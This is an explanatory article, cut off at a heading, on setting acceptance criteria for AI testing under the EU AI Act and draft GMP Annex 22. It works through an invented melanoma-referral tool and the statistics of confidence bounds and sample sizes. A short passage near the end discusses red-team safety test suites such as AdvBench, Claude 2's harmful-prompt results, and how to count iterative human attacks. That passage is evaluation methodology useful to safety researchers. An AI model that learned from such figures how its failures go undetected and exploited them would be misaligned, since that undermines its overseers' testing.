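# Testing AI systems against pre-defined acceptance criteria

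## What pre-defined tests are and what the law asks of them

An acceptance criterion is a pass condition that the testers of an AI system write down before they run the test. It names a metric (the quantity the test measures), a threshold (the value the metric must reach) and how certain the testers must be that the system reaches it. Manufacturers have long used such criteria to accept or reject goods, and makers of medicines and medical devices use them routinely. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, will soon require such tests for the systems it classes as high-risk.

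Most published test results for AI are benchmark scores, which are used to rank models. A benchmark is a shared set of questions or images on which anyone can run a model. If one model scores 91% and another 88%, a hospital knows which did better, but not whether 91% is good enough for its use or whether 88% would have been. The hospital's own cases may also be quite different from those in the benchmark. A benchmark can still be used in an acceptance test once someone has decided what score the particular use requires and why.

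### An invented example and the basic terms

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, general practitioners use a phone to photograph skin lesions on adult patients. A tool reads each photograph and answers "refer" or "do not refer". Two percent of these lesions are melanomas, a skin cancer that is far more dangerous when doctors find it late.

That description is the tool's intended use: the task, users, inputs and conditions for which the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) offers it. The AI Act's term is "intended purpose". CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the two main European standards bodies, follows the Act's definition closely and includes uses described in promotional and sales material as well as in the manual. A brochure that shows the tool on a child's arm could therefore extend the intended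 use beyond adults, and a test on adults alone would no longer cover it.

The tool learns from training data, here photographs with the correct answer attached. The team measures its performance on test data, a separate set of photographs used for nothing else. The correct answers come from a reference standard, such as a laboratory examination of tissue from the lesion.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Among 1,000 lesions in general practice, there are about 20 melanomas and 980 other lesions. If the tool answers "refer" for 18 of the melanomas, its sensitivity is 90%. If it answers "do not refer" for 784 of the other lesions, its specificity is 80%, and it refers the other 196 unnecessarily. A result needs both numbers. A tool that always answered "do not refer" would miss every melanoma but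 still have a specificity of 100% and classify 98% of all lesions correctly.

The criterion includes a degree of certainty because a test covers only a sample of cases. A tool that detects three in four melanomas overall would, by chance, detect at least 18 out of 20 in about one test in eleven. It would then pass a criterion that required only 90% on the test.

### Why the criterion comes first

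People who set acceptance criteria after seeing the results can usually find criteria that the system passes. The crudest way is to move the threshold. For example, a team whose tool found 88% of melanomas can decide that 85% was the right requirement. The team could have set the threshold below any result, so the pass is not evidence that the tool works well enough.

Choosing among results is harder to spot, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the tool falls just short of the threshold at each of ten clinics, and the test at each clinic wrongly passes such a tool 5% of the time. The chance that at least one clinic produces a pass is

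1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A team that looks at the results from all ten clinics and then presents a passing one as "the test" has a 40% chance of a false pass, though the team will still report an error rate of 5%. The same problem arises when a team chooses among patient groups or metrics after seeing the results. Metrics computed from the same photographs tend to rise and fall together, so choosing among them increases the chance of a false pass by a smaller amount.

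A team can do this in good faith. It might notice that most of the missed melanomas were in blurred photographs and reasonably conclude that nobody should judge a tool on blurred photographs. But excluding them after the test raises the score even though doctors will keep taking them. If the team had made this decision before the test, it would have been a limit on the intended use, and the product would have needed a way to reject blurred photographs.

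Developers learn as they go, and they may find that a criterion from the first month of a project measures the wrong thing. That is a good reason to revise the criterion, but it does not justify applying the new version to results they already have. They can use early tests to shape the criterion as much as they like, provided that they run the test used to decide acceptance after the criterion is final, on cases that played no part in choosing it.

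### What the tests are for

Regulators and developers use pre-defined tests for three purposes, and each puts a different question.

When the purpose is to find suitable risk controls (measures that lower the probability or severity of harm), the test checks whether a measure reduces the harm enough and what it makes worse. The skin-lesion team might consider a check that refuses blurred photographs. It would run the same cases with and without the check, and its criterion would cover both the additional melanomas detected and the usable photographs refused. A failure at this stage is useful because the team can try something else while it can still change the design.

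Confirming consistent performance means checking that one finished version reaches the threshold throughout its intended use. An average is weak evidence of this, because the tool could pass overall and still fail on dark skin or on older phones, or give different answers for two photographs of the same lesion taken a minute apart.

A test of the training data checks whether the training photographs resemble the ones doctors will take, so a team can fail it before training a tool. Photographs from a specialist clinic, for example, may be better lit and show melanoma much more often than photographs taken in general practice. If the test photographs come from the same clinic, a tool can do very well on them and badly in use, so a good performance result cannot replace a check of the data.

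### Article 9(6) to (8) of the AI Act

The Act's testing rules are in three paragraphs of Article 9, which covers risk management. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously over the system's whole life. They must identify the risks of normal use, estimate both those risks and the risks of foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against the risks they find. The residual risk, which remains after these measures, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

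Under paragraph 6, providers test "for the purpose of identifying the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Testing must also ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and comply with the other requirements in the same section of the Act. The paragraph states two of the three purposes explicitly. The compliance requirement covers the third, checking data, because the section includes Article 10 on data (and Article 15 on accuracy).

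Paragraph 7 allows providers to test in real-world conditions under the safeguards of Article 60. It does not oblige them to.

Under paragraph 8 of Article 9, providers may test at any point in development, as appropriate, but must do so before the system goes on the market or into service. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This is the same idea as an "acceptance criterion", an engineering term that Article 9 doesn't use but that appears in, for instance, the draft Annex 22 on AI in the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines.

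Article 9 does not define "probabilistic thresholds", and the phrase could mean two things. It may mean a threshold on a rate, such as the share of melanomas found, or a threshold that the system must reach with a stated degree of certainty. A criterion that gives both a rate and a certainty satisfies either reading, so a provider has little reason to wait for a court to settle the meaning. The word "probabilistic" also tempers paragraph 6, which requires testing to "ensure" consistent performance. A finite test cannot ensure this, but it can make it unlikely that poor performance has gone unnoticed.

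The skin-lesion tool is for adults, but a doctor may well use it on a teenager, and the article's duty to consider foreseeable misuse covers that case. Paragraph 9 separately requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Under paragraph 10, companies that already run a risk process under other EU law, as makers of medical devices do, may include these duties in that process.

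### Where the law stands in December 2026

None of these testing duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The adopted text sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists. Hiring and law enforcement are examples.
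- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, which Annex I lists.

Medical devices are Annex I products. A tool that helps a doctor decide whether a lesion may be cancer would normally need outside assessment as a medical device, which would make it a high-risk system with the August 2028 date. The European Union said it set this date mainly because the standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

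Under the Omnibus, if the first unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply, the provider can go on selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A skin-lesion tool that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore be sold for years without meeting Article 9, though it must still meet the medical device rules. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where device law and similar legislation protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15, and to what extent that legislation will then apply instead of those articles. It is therefore still unclear how much of Article 9(8) will apply directly to the tool. The Omnibus also opened real-world testing under Article 60 to Annex I products, which was previously available only for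 Annex III systems.

Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

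So far only one standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, has been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July as the first such standard, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, which governs how a provider organises its work. EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The standard may help a company show that it plans and records its tests properly, but it applies to every sector and so does not specify, for example, the sensitivity that a melanoma tool needs.

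The standard closest to Article 9 is prEN 18228, the risk management draft that supplied the definition of intended purpose above ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN-CENELEC sent it to national members for comment in May 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows a public enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November. The standard was still a draft at the start of December, and its text may change.

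The current draft has clauses on test plans, real-world testing and test reports, and it defines a test plan as a written document that belongs in the provider's risk management file. It also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual residual risks and for overall residual risk, but CEN-CENELEC wrote in the scope that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". These criteria concern harm to people, so the provider still has to translate them into test thresholds. If the skin-lesion company will accept at most two missed melanomas per 1,000 lesions, and 1,000 lesions include about 20 melanomas, the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 90%. Choosing the limit of two is harder than calculating the sensitivity, and neither Article 9 nor the draft specifies that limit.

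A provider could therefore choose a lenient threshold, fix it in advance as paragraph 8 requires, and pass. The Act also requires thresholds to suit the intended purpose, but this requirement is most effective when someone outside the company examines the choice. The skin-lesion tool would get such outside review. Under the amended Article 43, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assessment of a medical device must cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment before sale currently concerns only biometric systems. The provider of a hiring tool will therefore choose its own threshold and decide whether the tool has passed, and an authority may examine either decision only after the tool is in use.

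## Writing the criteria: intended use, metrics and thresholds

The AI Act requires providers to set their criteria before testing, but it gives no procedure for writing them. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft annex to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, gives fuller guidance. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international body of medicine inspectorates, and published it for comment in July 2025. It covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that accepts or rejects finished products.

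The annex would not apply to the skin-lesion tool, but its steps carry over easily. Before the test, a team describes the intended use, divides it into subgroups, chooses metrics, sets thresholds, names the person who approves them, and records all this.

The European Commission has not yet adopted the draft, so the clauses below may change. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

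### Describing the intended use

Under clause 3.1, a company describes in detail the model's task and the data the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". The company also identifies limitations and inputs that could be wrong or biased. An expert in the process is responsible for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing begins.

The common inputs to the skin-lesion tool are photographs, taken in a consulting room, of moles and other harmless spots on adults. The rare inputs take more thought to list: a lesion may be under a nail or partly covered by a tattoo, a photograph may show two lesions, and some melanomas have almost no pigment. The provider can include each of these in the intended use and test it, or exclude it and tell doctors so. If nobody lists a kind of input, the test will probably contain too few examples to show how well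 the tool handles it, and the instructions will not warn doctors about it.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online how a drug company's tool underrated some risks when used outside the conditions its developers had in mind. The company had built the tool to rate manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process) by risk. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. But when the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile", and without them it rated some high-risk deviations medium or low. A description of the tool's intended use that named the sites would have exposed the gap before anyone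 used it there. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site missing from its training data.

Clause 3.2 covers subgroups, which companies can define by the model's output, the site or equipment, the product's characteristics, or the type and severity of defect. For the skin-lesion tool, the equivalents would include the clinic, the phone, the patient's skin tone and the type of melanoma.

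Three skin-tone groups, three age bands, two sexes and two kinds of phone already make 36 combinations, and 200 melanomas spread over them average fewer than six each. The team can't set a useful criterion for every combination, so it has to pick the subgroups where it has some reason to expect worse performance or greater harm, and record why.

The description also covers the people who use the model. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, Clause 3.3 requires the company to describe that person's responsibility and monitor how consistently they carry it out. If the skin-lesion company expects general practitioners to catch the melanomas its tool misses, it needs evidence that they do.

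### Choosing metrics

The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. "Accuracy" here means how well a system does its task, which is broader than the statistical meaning, the share of all answers that are correct.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind the phrase "appropriate level": which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what threshold to accept. Using melanoma detection as an example, it argues that each choice involves a judgement about which errors and harms are acceptable.

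The invented tool shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose doctors photograph 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas. The current version, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.72, finds 190 melanomas and wrongly refers 2,744 people, so about 6.5% of its referrals are melanomas. The team could also use a stricter setting that refers fewer lesions, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The table compares both settings with a tool that never refers anyone.

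| | Melanomas found | Unnecessary referrals | Accuracy (share correct) | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Current setting | 190 | 2,744 | 72.5% | 83.5% | 0.12 |
| Stricter setting | 180 | 1,960 | 80.2% | 85.0% | 0.15 |

Accuracy ranks the useless tool first because it weights a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral equally, and harmless lesions far outnumber melanomas. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes that advantage. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of referrals that are melanomas. The stricter setting scores higher on both balanced accuracy and F1, although it misses 20 melanomas and the current setting misses 10.

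The current setting finds those 10 extra melanomas but leads to 784 more unnecessary referrals, or about 78 for each melanoma. Whether that is worthwhile is a medical and ethical question, but using balanced accuracy means accepting a fixed answer. The other lesions outnumber the melanomas 49 to 1, so this metric gives one melanoma the weight of 49 other lesions, which nobody at the company or the clinic chose.

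Combined metrics can have adjustable weights. In the F-score, the general form of F1, a parameter sets the weight of sensitivity relative to precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the parameter's effect is non-linear, so a team that knows its priorities may still struggle to express them, and an outside assessor may struggle to infer them. Reporting each metric separately is more transparent. The team must still decide how to trade false negatives against false positives, which it does by setting a threshold for each metric.

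Precision is useful for telling doctors how likely a referred lesion is to be melanoma, but it is a poor criterion here because it depends heavily on how common melanoma is. In a specialist clinic where 20% of lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 46%, compared with 6.5% in general practice.

### Deciding how to measure them

A metric also needs counting rules. Clause 9.2 of the draft annex suggests that a model might answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Suppose the skin-lesion tool did this for 20 of the 200 melanomas and found 171 of the remaining 180. Its sensitivity would be 95% if the team left out the undecided cases, but 85.5% if it counted them as missed. If doctors referred every undecided case, counting those as found would give 95.5%. Each figure is defensible in some setting, so the team has to choose the rule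 before it sees which rule would produce a pass.

Choosing test cases also involves a judgement about harm. A common method is to give each data set the same proportions of men and women, age groups and so on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a set can have the right proportions for each characteristic separately and still misrepresent combinations, such as black women. The overall score could then be good without anyone knowing how well the tool works for that group. They also note that keeping all of a patient's photographs in the same data set gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the set by device or image type.

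### Justifying a threshold

Under clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", a model's criteria should be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". The rule's appeal is that patients should not be worse off because a company has automated a process.

The rule is harder to apply when there is more than one metric. Suppose general practitioners working without the tool refer 160 of the 200 melanomas and 1,470 of the other lesions, which is a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The tool has higher sensitivity but lower specificity, so it would find 30 more melanomas and cause 1,274 more unnecessary referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a model must outperform people on every metric or only on one, and clause 4.3 does not settle this.

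The rule also requires measuring the old process. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. Drapeau cites no survey, but the claim is plausible. In the skin-lesion example, hospital records would show how many referred lesions were melanomas, but not how many melanomas doctors had not referred, because nobody examined tissue from the unreferred lesions. To find out, the company would have to follow up patients whom doctors had sent home.

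An existing process that performs badly may be a poor basis for a threshold, even if its performance is well measured. If 200 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas, a sensitivity of 0.80 means that 40 are missed, and matching that may not be enough if better tools exist. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links the appropriate level of accuracy to the intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider that matched a poor process and ignored much better products would have a weak argument that its system was accurate enough.

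When a tool is compared with people in general rather than with the process it replaces, the threshold depends greatly on whether those people are average doctors or the best specialists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues base the choice on the tool's role. They say a tool that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to general practitioners. The comparison is misleading when people and the tool work from different information. A doctor in the room can touch the lesion and ask how long it has been there, so a test using only photographs may understate how well doctors normally perform.

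A team can also start from the amount of harm it will tolerate, which may be the only option if a tool does something new. The earlier limit of two missed melanomas per 1,000 lesions gave a sensitivity of 0.90, but the result depends on how common melanoma is. The same limit would require 0.95 if 4% of lesions were melanomas and 0.80 if 1% were. A tool could meet this kind of limit by referring everybody. It could also meet the limit with all its misses in one group of patients, unless that group had its own threshold.

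Weighing the costs of both errors deals with that last problem. Suppose one missed melanoma is as bad as U unnecessary referrals. For 10,000 lesions, the total harm is then:

- 200U if the tool never refers anyone
- 9,800 if it refers everyone
- 10U + 2,744 at the current setting
- 20U + 1,960 at the stricter setting.

The current setting does less harm than referring nobody if U is above about 14, less than the stricter setting if U is above about 78, and less than referring everyone if U is below about 706.

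The value of U is hard to set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even assuming a valid value exists is controversial, since it treats a patient's death and the efficiency of a health system as comparable. But a team may not need an exact value. If the doctors and patients it consults give values between 100 and 500, the current setting is the best of the four options for all of them. If their values range from 20 to 500, their disagreement affects the design, and the team needs to resolve it.

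Copying the threshold from the model's current score is unjustified, because the score doesn't reflect what patients need. A team that measures a sensitivity of 0.95 and writes "at least 0.95" in the plan would have written 0.85 if the tool had scored 0.85. The tool is also likely to fail if the criterion applies to a 95% lower confidence bound. That bound exceeds the true sensitivity in at most 5% of repeated tests, so a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.95 will rarely show that it exceeds 0.95. The current score is still useful for deciding whether a formal test is worth running yet.

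Official standards are unlikely to make these decisions for providers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the planned European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, as a draft. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to set out procedures but leave the hard choices to providers.

### Approving and recording the criteria

Clause 4.2 makes a "subject matter expert" in the process responsible for defining the acceptance criteria. The company must document and approve these criteria before acceptance testing starts. For the skin-lesion tool, the expert could be a dermatologist who knows what happens to patients after a referral and after a missed melanoma. Engineers can tell the dermatologist what the tool can achieve, but their hopes for the product are a poor basis for deciding how many misses are acceptable.

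The approved criteria go into a test plan. Clause 7.2 lists its contents:

- a summary of the intended use
- the metrics and acceptance criteria
- a reference to the test data
- a script with every step of the test
- the method for calculating each metric.

Other clauses restrict some of the ways a team could adjust the result later. The company specifies in advance any processing of the test data, such as resizing photographs, and explains why the processing matches real use. If it excludes data, departs from the plan or misses a criterion, it must document and justify this. A team can therefore still remove blurred photographs after the test, but it must record its reasons where an inspector can see them.

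As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics in their documentation and to give the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom they intend it to be used. A provider that had followed the steps in the draft annex would already have most of this material.

### Industry objections to the draft annex

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) commented in detail on the draft. Its most general criticism was that regulators should specify what they want to see and let companies decide how to provide it. It proposed deleting the sentence in clause 4.2 that names the responsible expert and requires approval before testing.

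Regulators have some sympathy with the general point. According to EMA, they said at the February meeting with industry that very detailed rules on AI may not be feasible because so much depends on context. But approval before the test matters, because without a dated approval, an inspector has no good way to tell whether the company chose the criterion before or after it saw the score. ISPE's suggested wording still refers to a full plan before the test phase, so the practical disagreement may be fairly small.

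ISPE also wanted to remove the examples of metrics in clause 4.1, such as sensitivity and the F1 score, because companies might treat them as compulsory. These metrics suit models that classify things, whereas a model that predicts a quantity needs a metric such as the average size of its errors. The existing wording of the clause seems sufficient to address this concern, because the choice of metrics depends on the case and the list is explicitly incomplete.

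The objection to "no decrease" is stronger. ISPE argued that introducing AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible, and suggested applying the rule only where one is possible. That is reasonable, but a company that uses this exception still needs a threshold. The revised clause could require the company to justify a tolerable rate of harm instead, so that the companies that know least about their old process don't get the easiest test.

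ISPE also objected to the requirement that test data cover the "full sample space", because it feared inspectors might read this as a demand to test every possible input. It proposed "the full range of the intended use", with relevant common, rare and edge cases. This wording is better because no finite test can include every input, and it does not weaken the criteria.

The largest dispute is about scope. The draft divides uses into critical and non-critical. For critical uses, it excludes language models and models that keep learning. ISPE called the division too simple and asked for graduated levels of risk. EMA has not rejected that request. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 where the agency sought expert evidence on safeguards that might allow the excluded models under a risk-based approach.

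### The criteria for the skin-lesion tool

The invented company's dermatologist approves four criteria:

- sensitivity of at least 0.90 overall
- specificity of at least 0.70 overall
- sensitivity of at least 0.85 on recent phones
- sensitivity of at least 0.85 on older phones.

In each case, the 95% lower confidence bound has to reach the threshold, so the test score must be higher than the threshold by a margin that depends on the number of test cases.

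The overall sensitivity threshold comes from the limit of two missed melanomas per 1,000 lesions. The specificity threshold comes from the capacity of the local dermatology clinics, which can see about 3,150 people for every 10,000 lesions photographed. With a specificity of 0.70, the tool would refer 3,140 people even if it found every melanoma.

The company also compares these minimum values with its estimate for unaided general practitioners. A tool that only just met the minimums would find 20 more melanomas in 10,000 lesions than the practitioners would, but it would wrongly refer 1,470 more people, about 74 for each additional melanoma. The dermatologist accepts this trade-off and records why. If the company had read "no decrease" strictly, it would have had to require a specificity of 0.85, and the current version would have had no chance of passing.

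The phone thresholds are lower than the overall one because each subgroup contains fewer melanomas, which makes a high bound harder to demonstrate. This is a concession to the cost of testing, since a missed melanoma is just as dangerous when the photograph comes from an old phone. The overall criterion still limits how many melanomas the tool can miss. If half the melanomas appear in photographs from older phones and the tool finds only 85% of those, it must find at least 95% of the rest to reach 0.90 overall. A real tool would need further criteria, including for skin tone, but the example omits them to keep the arithmetic short.

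The tool must meet all four criteria. If the lower bound for overall sensitivity is 0.88, it fails, however few people it refers unnecessarily.

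## How many test cases a pass needs, and why test data must stay unseen

The company requires the 95% lower confidence bound on the skin-lesion tool's sensitivity to be at least 0.90. Suppose the tool finds 92 of the 100 melanomas in its test. Its measured sensitivity is 0.92, but it fails because the lower bound is below 0.90. It would pass if it found 190 of 200.

### Calculating the lower confidence bound

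The calculation treats each melanoma as a separate draw, like a toss of a weighted coin. The tool finds the melanoma with probability s, its true sensitivity, and otherwise misses it. If the draws are independent, the number found among n melanomas, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Nobody knows s, but a low s makes a good result improbable. If the tool finds x melanomas, the lower bound L is the sensitivity at which it would have had exactly a 5% chance of finding x or more:

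P(X ≥ x, if s = L) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, which was published in 1934. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses it to decide whether to accept changes to an AI grader. The paper gives the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, which a spreadsheet can compute.

If a tool finds 92 of 100 melanomas, L is about 0.86. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90 would find at least 92 in 32% of such tests. If a tool finds 190 of 200, L is about 0.92, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would find at least 190 in fewer than 1% of tests. To pass, a tool has to find at least 96 of 100 melanomas, or at least 188 of 200.

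Textbooks also give a simpler formula based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software that learns by trial and error, avoids that formula because it is unreliable for rates close to 0 or 1. If a tool finds ten melanomas out of ten, the simple formula gives a lower bound of 1.00, which implies no uncertainty after only ten cases, whereas the exact bound is 0.74.

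### Ruling out rare failures

The arithmetic is simplest when the system makes no errors at all. If it fails with probability p, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of failure-free cases needed to show that the failure rate is below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
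|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires about ten times as many cases. A single failure raises the first figure from 299 to 473. The last column is important for widely used systems because a company could test 2,995 cases, see no failures, and still have a product that fails almost 1,000 times in a million uses.

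Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this rule to eight published test suites that companies use as evidence of AI safety. The largest had 2,100 cases. AdvBench, a widely cited suite, has 520 harmful requests, so refusing them all shows only that a model's failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would refuse all 520 requests 59% of the time. Kaur does not conclude that the suites are useless, and AdvBench is large enough to detect common failures, though far too small to detect rare ones. A model that failed 1% of the time would refuse all 520 requests only about once in 200 attempts.

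*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test produces no harmful outputs, the exact lower bound on the harm rate is zero. The result therefore cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 uses.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that critical software often had to meet requirements near or beyond the limit of what anyone could demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their work was prompted by a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If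 the machine fails and engineers change the software, the count starts again for the new version.

The target for cars is less extreme but still demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough. Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A large fleet can therefore produce the evidence quickly, but only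 after many cars are already on the road.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends testing dangerous conditions more heavily, because random tests may rarely include them. For example, a random sample of 200 melanomas might include only two or three under a nail. If the skin-lesion team collects 59 nail melanomas and the tool finds them all, the team has shown a sensitivity of at least 0.95 for that kind. It can combine this result with those for other kinds if it knows how common each kind is. This method doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of, and for the rarest harms a company also needs other evidence, such as evidence that a backup works when the AI fails.

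### The chance that a good tool passes

A strict criterion protects patients from bad tools but can also fail good ones. The chance that a tool with a given true performance passes is called the test's power, and researchers often plan for 80%. For the sensitivity criterion of 0.90, exact binomial calculations give these requirements:

| True sensitivity | Melanomas needed for 80% power | Misses allowed | Photographs needed if 2% show melanoma |
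|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 179 | 11 | 8,950 |
| 0.92 | 1,290 | 111 | 64,500 |

The photograph counts assume one photograph per lesion and are averages, since the number of melanomas in a random sample varies.

The margin between the true performance and the threshold matters far more than anything else. An approximation shows why. If s₀ is the threshold and s₁ the true sensitivity, then

n ≈ [(1.645√(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842√(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₁ − s₀)]²

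The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk of a false pass and the 80% power. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for failure rates. Because the margin is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases. A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.91 would need about 5,400 melanomas, or about 270,000 photographs. It would then probably be cheaper to improve the tool than to enlarge the test.

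The approximation gives 183 and 1,302 for the two rows of the table, which is close enough for planning. However, adding cases can lower a tool's exact chance of passing, because the number of misses allowed has to be a whole number. Tests with 179 and 190 melanomas both allow 11 misses, so a tool with a sensitivity of 0.95 has an 81% chance of passing the smaller test but only a 76% chance of passing the larger one. A team should therefore calculate the pass mark and the power for the exact number of cases it plans to use.

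The company can reduce the number of photographs by collecting melanomas separately, because only melanomas count towards sensitivity. The extra melanomas have to resemble the ones general practitioners see. Specificity is much easier to establish. About 8,770 of 8,950 photographs would show other lesions, so a tool with a true specificity of 0.72 has a better than 99% chance of meeting the criterion of 0.70.

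Power also affects how likely a passing tool is to be good. Suppose 100 companies each test a tool on 179 melanomas, and 95 of the tools are just below the threshold while five have a sensitivity of 0.95. About five of the weak tools and four of the good ones will pass, so more than half the passes are false even though the false-pass rate is 5%. A regulator can do little about the quality of the tools that companies submit, but a company can check its tool on development data first and avoid sending a weak one to the final test.

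### Related cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of the same melanoma are not independent, because a tool that misses the melanoma in one will probably miss it in the others.

Kaur uses a standard correction that survey statisticians call the design effect. If each group contains m related cases and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n cases are worth about

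n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose the skin-lesion test has 200 photographs, four for each of 50 melanomas, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 80 independent cases. If the tool gives the right answer on 95% of them, the lower bound is about 0.92 when the team counts photographs but about 0.89 when it counts 80 cases, and the tool fails. This is only a rough guide, because the exact bound needs a real count of independent cases. Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. A simpler solution is to use one photograph of one lesion from each patient, chosen by a rule in the test plan.

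Kaur found an example in Anthropic's model card (a technical description of a model) for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported that four led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is more relevant. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful.

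If a human expert attacks a system by sending 100 messages, adjusting each one after reading the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, preferably with another person.

### Several criteria and repeated attempts

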